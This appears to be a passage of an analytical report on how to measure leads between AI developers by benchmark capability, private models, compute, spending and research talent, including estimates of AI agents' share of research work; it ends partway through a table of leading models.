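The measured lead also depends on who runs the test. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compares American and Chinese models in percentages rather than months. The American lead in March 2026 was between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the metric. Developers' reported scores for their own models were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent results, a bias as large as most estimates of the lead. SPAR found no significant difference in this bias between American and Chinese developers, so it should roughly cancel when both sides report their own scores, but not when one side's figures come from the developer and the other's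 from an independent tester.

The ECI may also underrate particular developers. Epoch AI found that the main pattern in its benchmark data was general capability, but it also found a second pattern, which it called "Claudiness" because it set Anthropic's Claude models apart. An index that gives each model one number can't capture this second pattern. The ECI may therefore underrate Claude's particular strengths, in which case Anthropic's true position is somewhat better than the table of developer lags implies.

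One remedy is to score models separately in each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the general estimates of difficulty and slope but recalculates each model's capability from benchmarks in a single domain, such as software engineering or mathematics. The cybersecurity version adds further tests. Separate scores can show whether a lead is broad or comes from one subject. For Plan C, in which a company wants models that can take over AI research, a lead in software engineering would probably be more relevant than a lead in the general score.

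Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI and chip industries, raise a more basic objection. They argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". People design each one to distinguish between the models of their day. The paper therefore divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, rather than drawing one continuous trend. For each era, they chose benchmarks that people cared about at the time, such as short word problems and single-function programming tasks for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ran most of the tests themselves.

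Cloutier and colleagues found that open models matched the closed model that began each era in half the time they had taken in the era before. Epoch AI found a slight increase in the lag, from three to four months, but it measured how far followers are behind the current frontier rather than how long they take to match a landmark model. The two findings are compatible because followers can match each landmark faster without getting closer to the frontier, if the leader's next model also arrives sooner.

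The ECI partly answers the objection, because it was built to link old and new tests. But the links assume that models in every era differ mainly in the amount of one general capability. If agents need abilities that earlier tests did not measure, a point gained in 2026 may not represent the same kind of progress as a point gained in 2023. The halving also can't be extrapolated with much confidence, because it is based on only three eras and on a choice of models and tests that SemiAnalysis admits is partly subjective.

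### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these lags compare models that outsiders can test. Developers have their models for some time before outsiders do, and Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their best ones, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Their private lead may be longer or shorter than their public one.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, but the September edition of the ECI has no score for the model. At the end of March, Anthropic's best public model on the ECI was Claude Opus 4.6, 3.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic first took the top position in the era of reasoning models on 9 June, with Claude Fable 5. For at least ten weeks, then, the index placed Anthropic behind OpenAI without counting a model that Anthropic already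 had. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was ahead in March, since OpenAI may also have had a better model that it hadn't released.

OpenAI also used GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing it to customers. It discussed the unreleased model publicly on 7 August 2026 and began to roll it out on 3 September. Two days later Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's programming agent Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before it was generally available. He said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months, from the middle of 2027 to its developer conference in 2026 (post quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*).

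Sottiaux's statement suggests that a private model can gain its developer more time than the weeks it stays private, but it does not establish a six-month lead. He was talking about some of the company's plans, he had an obvious interest in praising the model, and nobody outside can check what would have happened without it. Liberty, who writes a newsletter on technology and investing, cites OpenAI's figure that by mid-August AI agents in its research organisation did 3.1 days of work for every human working day. He adds that this does not make research 3.1 times as fast, because other steps become the bottleneck. He thinks the important question is whether a private lead helps a developer build its next model faster than the methods behind that lead spread to competitors.

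OpenAI still had a private lead over the public after releasing Astra. On 8 September, five days after the rollout began, the company attributed a mathematical result to a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

### Putting bounds on the hidden lead

Some simple arithmetic helps here. Suppose that the leader holds its models back for *h*ₗ months before release and the follower holds its own back for *h*ᶠ months. The leader then reached any given level *h*ₗ months earlier than its release dates indicate, and the follower reached it *h*ᶠ months earlier. So

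private lag = public lag + *h*ₗ − *h*ᶠ.

If both developers hold their models back equally long, the public lag is correct, even though both have better models than anyone outside has seen. Otherwise, it is off by the difference between their delays. If OpenAI's delay were between one and six months and Moonshot AI's between zero and two, Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months would become anything from 3.4 to 10.4 months. These delays are assumptions, but they show that even moderate uncertainty about them can matter more than the choice between the two methods of calculation.

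Dated evidence can set a minimum for each delay. An outside evaluation, a public statement or a result obtained with an unreleased model proves that the model existed by that date. For Astra, the delay was at least 27 days, from 7 August to 3 September, and Sottiaux's account of changed plans suggests it was longer. Once a model has been released and scored, a researcher can backdate it in the developer's record to the earlier date and recalculate past lags. The main complication is that models continue to improve during training and testing, so the early version may have been weaker than the one outsiders eventually scored.

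The maximum delay is harder to establish, because a developer that announces nothing may have no better model or may be keeping one secret. The date the training run started would set a limit if outsiders knew it. Without that date, one can estimate the effect of several assumed delays. At 14 points a year, each extra month of delay adds about 1.2 points that the public index does not show, though this estimate will be too low if private models also speed up the development of their successors.

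Developers could narrow the range by disclosing a little more. According to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has adapted the ECI for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results connect the internal data with the public data, so the internal scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic could still report how far its best unreleased model was ahead of its best public model on its internal scale, along with scores for a few well-known models for reference. An independent evaluator would need to check the figures and have similar access to at least one competitor, because one developer's private progress is not enough to establish a private lead.

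## Measuring a lead in compute

Outsiders can estimate a developer's compute without much cooperation, because a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts, or the bill for renting one, is harder to hide than a model. However, "more compute" can mean more chips, a larger site, higher spending, more capacity left for research or a bigger training run, and developers rank differently on each.

### Chips used and chips owned

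Different chips need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's maximum rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Chips used | 90% interval | Chips owned by the developer or its parent |
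|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | hardly any |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 4.98 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | hardly any |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.31 |
| xAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 0.55 |

If developers were ranked by the chips they own, Google would be far ahead and OpenAI and Anthropic would come last, because those two rent their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It is better to compare the chips developers can use, but these are harder to estimate.

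Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used 1.58 million H100-equivalents. It starts with chip sales, which it infers mainly from the revenue of Nvidia and other suppliers, and estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents. Only about 69% of these, or 3.42 million, were running, because new chips take weeks or months to install. Google's finance chief has said that around half of its AI compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's research and models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the running chips. The total number of chips is fairly well known, but DeepMind's share of them could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

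OpenAI's figure is better supported. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling. The main doubt is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment or also cooling and other overheads. If it includes overheads, OpenAI would have had only a little over a million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from its cloud spending gives 1.64 million, which supports the higher figure. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 and power implies 384,000.

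The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts. According to Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, the memo also claimed that OpenAI was "materially ahead and widening", so OpenAI had an interest in a low number. Epoch AI found some independent support for the figure in two Amazon sites, which probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents in addition to the chips it rented elsewhere.

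The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. But overlap can also make a ranking look less certain than it is, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks, the estimates for Google and Meta would both fall, and their order might not change.

A developer's total also depends on which chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. Including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. Anthropic pays for the equivalent chips at its cloud partners, so its total already includes them.

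### The largest site

Researchers estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images and local permits. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so the cooling equipment outside the buildings indicates roughly how much power the chips use. Jacobs describes in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* how Epoch AI counts the fans on the cooling units and measures their diameter. This estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. Company statements and permits for gas turbines help narrow the range. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reports that, overall, Epoch AI is 80% confident that a site's true power lies between 66% and 150% of its estimate. However accurate, a power estimate does not show who uses the site.

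Data centers can rank differently by power than by computing capacity. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had over 600 megawatts of computing equipment. xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis together had about 580 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's figures for the number of chips and the power each one needs. But the Colossus sites had more computing capacity, with 554,000 H100-equivalents compared with Project Rainier's 470,000, because many of their chips were newer Nvidia models that do more computation per watt.

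Ranking developers by site is also a poor guide to their total compute. xAI had the fewest chips of the five developers, but nearly all of them were in Memphis, while OpenAI had the most and spread them widely. In September 2026, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Texas was still less powerful than Rainier. By mid-2026, xAI's Colossus sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but Anthropic was renting all of the first site and part of the second.

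### Spending and what is left for research

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Press reports put Anthropic's spending at $6.8 billion, and its IPO prospectus later listed $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The press figure was only 7% too low, if both figures cover the same costs. Based on the prospectus figure, OpenAI spent 2.2 times as much as Anthropic but had only about 1.5 times as many H100-equivalents at the end of the year.

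Several things could explain the difference. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, so that the December count would include all the new chips but the bill would cover only a few months of them. It also uses many of Amazon's and Google's own chips, which are probably cheaper than Nvidia's. The companies' accounting may differ too.

The spending gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

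The total value of contracts for future compute is a poor measure of a lead. Anthropic is already ahead by this measure, with commitments of about $895 billion to OpenAI's roughly $750 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, but estimates of Anthropic's total vary. Reuters reported $518 billion of obligations, while Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, added up the deals named in the filing and got about $800 billion. Some of this spending is also optional, since Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

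For building the next model, the compute left after serving customers is more relevant than the total. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, which leaves roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research, including training. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use. (Internal use includes running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, only some of whom do research.)

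If Anthropic had been using two thirds of its chips for research at the end of 2025, that would have been about 790,000 chips, and OpenAI's advantage would have been about a tenth instead of nearly half. Anthropic's actual share was probably lower, since it was only about 50% in the first half of 2025.

Google DeepMind may have had more research compute than either. Its parent, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion of expenses in 2025 in a category that is mostly shared AI research, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on all research and development. Google also pays less for each unit of compute, because it designs its own chips and doesn't have to pay a cloud company. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind had about a million H100-equivalents of research compute. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training uses 40% of Google's entire fleet, which would be closer to 1.4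 million, but Epoch AI finds that hard to reconcile with half the fleet going to the cloud business.

### The largest training run

For an open-weight model, outsiders can often calculate the training compute from the number of weights and training tokens. Developers of closed models usually publish neither number. For OpenAI's o1, Epoch AI offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards. Epoch AI's explorer of chip users covers each developer's total capacity but not individual training runs, so it does not show which company trained the largest model of 2026.

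Cluster size doesn't reliably show who leads either, because a developer's largest training run may use far fewer chips than its largest cluster holds. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, on 32,000. The largest run also doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch AI mentions xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 as models that were probably inefficient for their size.

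To compare training runs with budgets, researchers have to convert FLOP into dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where the peak speed is in FLOP per second and utilisation is the fraction of it that the run achieves. They assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 made for China, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then cost between $12 million and $56 million. So even someone who knew the FLOP exactly could be wrong about the cost by a factor of several.

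MiniMax and Zhipu AI disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs behind their released models and compared the results with those for OpenAI:

| Company | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
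| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three spent far more on experiments and other research than on final runs. Followers that save on experiments by copying the leader should put a larger share of their spending into final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this prediction, but Zhipu AI hardly does. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. This is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on those models.

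These figures are also shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

### From a compute ratio to months

A ratio in compute can be turned into a calendar lag. If the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year, then after t months it has grown by a factor of g^(t/12). Setting this equal to the ratio R between leader and follower gives

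months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g).

The answer is the time since the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. It depends a good deal on which growth rate one uses. For a tenfold gap:

| Growing quantity | Growth per year | Lag for a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 17 months |
| OpenAI's chips, in H100-equivalents | 4× | 20 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 25 months |
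| Computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 30 months |

Heffernan quotes the fivefold rate in *The 2030 Compute Landscape* from Epoch AI, whose figure covers the period since 2020. The lowest rate, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, covers the whole industry since 2024.

A lag in spending or compute should be calculated from the growth rate of that same quantity. Spending grows more slowly than compute because a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year. If two developers pay the same prices on the same date, a tenfold gap in spending is also a tenfold gap in compute. But the leader reached the follower's current spending 25 months ago and its current compute about 20 months ago.

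The choice of quantity matters just as much when the gap is small. OpenAI's 1.5-fold advantage over Anthropic in chips is a lead of a little over three months at fourfold annual growth. In spending, OpenAI's lead was nearly a year, because Anthropic spent $7.33 billion in 2025, slightly more than the $6.8 billion OpenAI spent in 2024.

### Why the measured lag is shorter

Anthropic's lead in spending over Chinese developers is much larger. In Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, which corresponds to a lead of at least 17 months at fivefold annual growth. If the two Chinese companies had spent equal amounts, Anthropic would have outspent each at least 20-fold, a lead of at least 22 months. However, Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months on the ECI.

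Part of the difference may come from comparing different companies. The seven-month figure is for the best Chinese model on each date, whichever company made it, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI may not resemble the best-resourced Chinese developer. Estimates of China's compute may also be too low, because Epoch AI's count of chip owners leaves out smuggled chips.

A gap in total budgets can also exaggerate the gap in final training runs. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's research budget and spends 9.6% of it on final runs, as OpenAI did, while the follower spends 22.6% of its own, as MiniMax did. The gap in final runs is then only 4.2-fold, or about 11 months. If the follower instead spends the same share as Zhipu AI, the gap is 7.8-fold, or 15 months.

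Another explanation is that the formula leaves out progress in methods. The leader's older models were weaker both because it had less compute and because it knew less about how to use it. A follower with the leader's old amount of compute and today's methods should therefore do better than the leader did then. Suppose, for illustration, that new methods spread immediately to all developers and make a given amount of compute three times as effective each year. The frontier then advances as if compute grew 15-fold a year, and a tenfold gap in compute amounts to a lead of only 10 months. This explanation holds even if the follower uses its chips no better than the leader does.

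The follower may also use its compute more efficiently than the leader. If compute grows fivefold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 2.6-fold gap in compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need to be about four times as efficient to stay within seven months. DeepSeek's R1 is one example of a similar case. It trailed OpenAI's preview of o1 by about four months on several benchmark thresholds and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the rough estimate for o1.

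It is less clear where a lasting fourfold advantage would come from. Epoch AI points out that a technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. A chip shortage may push a developer to try risky ideas that save compute, but testing whether they work at scale takes compute, which favours the leader. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models. Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising route for a follower and thinks it might reduce the compute needed several times over, though probably not tenfold. That is about the fourfold advantage required, but Epoch AI describes the evidence as patchy.

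Diminishing returns alone don't shorten the lag, even though the leader's last billion dollars presumably adds less than its first. If capability depended only on training compute, the follower would match the leader's old model once it had as much compute as the leader used to train it, however little each extra FLOP added.

Diminishing returns to compute affect the lag only when something else is also improving. In the invented example above, suppose multiplying compute by 100 has only the effect that multiplying it by 10 had before. Compute then contributes less to the leader's advantage, while the shared methods improve as fast as before, and the lag falls from 10 months to about 7. This matches the measured average, but a fourfold efficiency advantage with no diminishing returns would match it too, so the lag alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

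## Measuring a lead in talent

If one developer gets more capability than another out of the same chips, its researchers are an obvious explanation. But a lead in talent can mean more researchers, better researchers, a group that works well together, or more knowledge of which methods work. That knowledge goes well beyond published papers and includes which promising ideas failed at scale, something a rival would have to pay to find out for itself.

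Outsiders can roughly count a developer's staff and guess at their quality from pay or publications. Teamwork and know-how leave little public trace, and a few departures can remove them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that four senior people, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, left Google DeepMind in August 2026 to found a startup together. This loss would hardly show in a headcount. Two months earlier, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, had moved to Anthropic. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed, so Anthropic got part of a working team. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) argues that research depends on trust, institutional memory and years of working together, and that frequent exits delay projects, though it doesn't measure the delay.

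Unlike a lead in teamwork, a lead in know-how can disappear even if the developer keeps all its knowledge. When a researcher leaves for a competitor, the old employer may still have the code and colleagues who understand it, but now the competitor understands it too. Even a rough idea of what works can help a competitor a lot. Epoch AI describes an academic team that knew only the broad design of AlphaFold 2 and built its own version within seven months. The team's version scored 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The missing details may explain some of the difference, but the academics probably also used about half as much compute.

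### Counting staff

Even a simple headcount can be wrong by a factor of two. In November 2026, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* repeated an estimate that Anthropic had "more than 2,500" employees. The company's prospectus listed 5,300 at the end of September, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

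Many of these people do no research. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, found that recruiting, finance and legal staff make up about 17% of the workforce at six frontier developers. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that 56% of Anthropic's employees are technical, which would be roughly 3,000 people. Juniors have also fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires, a change that would not show up in a headcount that treats new graduates and experienced researchers alike.

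Zeki Data, a British company, tries to count only the relevant people. It used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people at ten companies, including research scientists, machine-learning engineers and similar staff but not managers or executives. Nolan notes that people without a public profile may be missing.

### Who stays and who moves

SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to calculate how many employees were still at a company two years after joining. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports SignalFire's later figures for engineers, which compare hires with departures. Zeki makes the same comparison for research and advanced engineering staff.

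| Developer | Still there after two years, all staff | Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire, 2025) | Research staff hired per one lost (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 2.07 | 3 |

Zeki's other three ratios are for 2025. SignalFire left xAI out of the retention comparison because xAI was too new. SignalFire also could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of Meta's staff on LinkedIn.

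Anthropic comes first in every column, but its two hiring ratios differ by a factor of eight. SignalFire's own retention figure implies that about 11% of Anthropic's staff leave each year. If the company had hired only 2.68 people for each one lost, it would have grown by less than a fifth a year, but its workforce grew more than fivefold in 21 months. Zeki's ratio fits that growth much better, although the periods and types of staff do not match exactly.

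A high ratio of hires to departures mostly reflects fast growth. Suppose two developers each lose 10% of their research staff in a year. One grows by 152%, Zeki's annual figure for Anthropic, and the other by 27%, its figure for Google DeepMind. The first has to hire 162 people for every 100 it started with, or about 16 for each person lost. The second has to hire 37, or fewer than four for each person lost, even though it loses staff at the same rate.

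When a company grows this quickly, its retention rate can leave out most of its current staff. Anthropic's 80% rate covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, but more than four fifths of its staff in September 2026 had joined after 2024. The early hires also had an unusual reason to stay. After Anthropic listed its shares, 96% of employees held more than $1 million of them, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. Andrew Benson, whose company tracks private shareholdings, thinks the cost of leaving had discouraged departures. If so, retention could fall as employees sell their shares.

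Moves between particular developers seem more directly relevant to a lead, since the people who move take know-how with them. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. But a lopsided ratio can come from a small number of moves. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, lists six main sources of Anthropic's recruits. Google is first, often through DeepMind, and OpenAI is not on the list. Zeki's figures also suggest that DeepMind is an important source, since a quarter of those who left it in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

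Percentages can also make a loss of expertise look worse than it is. Nolan reports that DeepMind had a net loss in language and multimodal models, because specialists in them made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. But if DeepMind hired two people for each one it lost, it gained about 31 specialists for every 19 who left. The number of specialists probably rose, even if their share of the staff fell.

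### Pay and publications

If developers compete for the best people, pay should partly reflect quality. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek receive 14 monthly payments a year of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan each, or $100,000 to $200,000 in total. Epoch AI says that the American salaries are about twice as high even after accounting for purchasing power. But its dollar figures imply seven yuan to the dollar, which is roughly the market exchange rate, and a yuan buys more in China than that rate suggests. A full adjustment would probably shrink the difference. The salaries also reflect the cost of hiring in two separate labour markets, so a twofold gap would not mean that the American researchers are twice as good.

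Company totals are even harder to interpret. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in one quarter, or about $322,000 per employee, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Nearly two thirds of that was stock, so the total depends heavily on the company's valuation. Stock gains also depend on when an employee joined. Benson points out that a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 will probably end up with more than a senior one who joined in early 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's very large offers to selected researchers in 2025 because, he said, the people Meta picked were no more skilled than colleagues it had not approached. He was defending his own pay policy, but the argument seems right for offers made to a few famous researchers.

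Authorship identifies people who have done important work. Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama model had 14 authors, only three of whom still worked at the company by August 2025. The AlphaFold 2 paper had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. These counts treat all authors as equal contributors and leave out anyone who joined later. They are also weak evidence of whether the team still exists, since DeepMind has moved most of the AlphaFold 2 authors to other projects over the past year, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites.

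Authorship is also becoming a less useful measure of talent as developers publish less. In 2025, DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. The embargo protects know-how but also hides who produced it. Zeki thinks the stricter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers who want to publish.

### When researchers can make up for compute

The value of a talent lead to a developer short of chips depends on how easily researchers and research compute can replace each other. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures this. If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer that minimises its costs will use about 2% more compute per researcher. Economists call the two substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, more of one is of little use without more of the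 other.

Economists often describe research effort F with the formula

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. As an invented example, let the weights be equal and set the leader's compute, labour and research effort all to 1. A follower has a tenth of the compute. With σ = 2, it matches the leader when ½ × √0.1 + ½ × √L = 1, which gives an L of 2.8. It therefore needs 2.8 times as many researchers, or equally many who are each 2.8 times as productive. Other values of σ give very different answers:

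| σ | Research labour the follower needs, relative to the leader's |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.89 | 24 times |
| 0.5 | no amount is enough; its effort stays below 20% of the leader's |
| 0 | no amount is enough; its effort stays at 10% of the leader's |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the baseline version, the size of this response gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

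The other version accounts for the growing size of frontier models, which may require larger experiments. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could support, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no amount of talent can make up for a lack of experiments.

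The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of possible experiments the same for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research.

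The baseline estimate is not very stable either. It fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. In the example above, that change raises the labour needed from 2.5 times the leader's to 24 times, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

Good researchers can save compute by choosing and designing experiments carefully if small experiments reliably predict results at full scale. But if an idea's faults appear only near frontier scale, even excellent researchers need large amounts of compute to find them.

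A follower would also have to hire more or better researchers than the leader, and Epoch AI doubts this is common. The leaders can pay more and probably already have the best people. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most notable innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore thinks talent probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

### Research labour from models

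Whitfill and Wu assumed that models did no research before 2025. The same assumption about 2026 would clearly be wrong. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure counts running time, including that of agents started by other agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

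Anthropic reports a much higher ratio for its research organisations, 19 agent hours for each human hour in August. This does not show that its researchers had six times as much help as OpenAI's, because the companies may count agents and staff differently. OpenAI's "researchers" include people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The amount of work done in an agent hour also varies, since a slow model takes more hours to do the same task.

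Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. This is closer to a measure of responsibility than of running time, but it depends on how one divides up the research and what counts as leading. It is also, again, the company's own measure. METR (2026) warns that AI's contribution relative to human effort is hard to assess and that reports favour successes. Capability gains would be a better test, but they can be observed only after the new model exists, and they come partly from human researchers and training compute.

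Even so, a developer can now get some research labour from compute. The median researcher at OpenAI uses over $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. That comes to $150,000 over 250 working days, a little under half of a junior researcher's pay. At the 90th percentile, the annual figure is $1.75 million. Competitors can get such labour too, though not from a model that its developer keeps private. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude.

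Agents may also supply some of the know-how that companies used to lose when employees left. OpenAI says its agents are good at solving problems with its internal research infrastructure, and one team there has stopped holding the sessions where it helped colleagues with their experiments. But high-level planning remains a tiny part of what agents do at OpenAI, and people still choose which ideas to pursue.

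*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Making AI cheaper to run increases the labour available for the tasks AI can do, but only more capable AI reduces the share that needs humans. Until that share is small, researchers with good judgement could become more valuable as agents multiply, because more work would be waiting on their decisions.

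Compute can also become the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute that runs their experiments. A developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between the two. If labour and experiments are complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, running more agents could slow research down, because it would leave fewer chips to test their ideas.

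## How long leads last

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. When Epoch AI published this count in July 2026, the longest lead by any later model was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. The seventeen models that led after GPT-4 did so for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but in many of those cases a company's new model replaced its own previous one rather than overtaking a rival's. A developer that replaces its own leading model every seven weeks can stay in front for years.

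### From models to developers

Epoch AI's September 2026 edition lists every record model with its developer and release date, so readers can merge consecutive records by the same company. The table's last row ends on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

| Developer | At the top | Days | Record models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2024 | 352 | GPT-4 |
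| Anthropic | February to April 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | April to June 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google DeepMind | March to April 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
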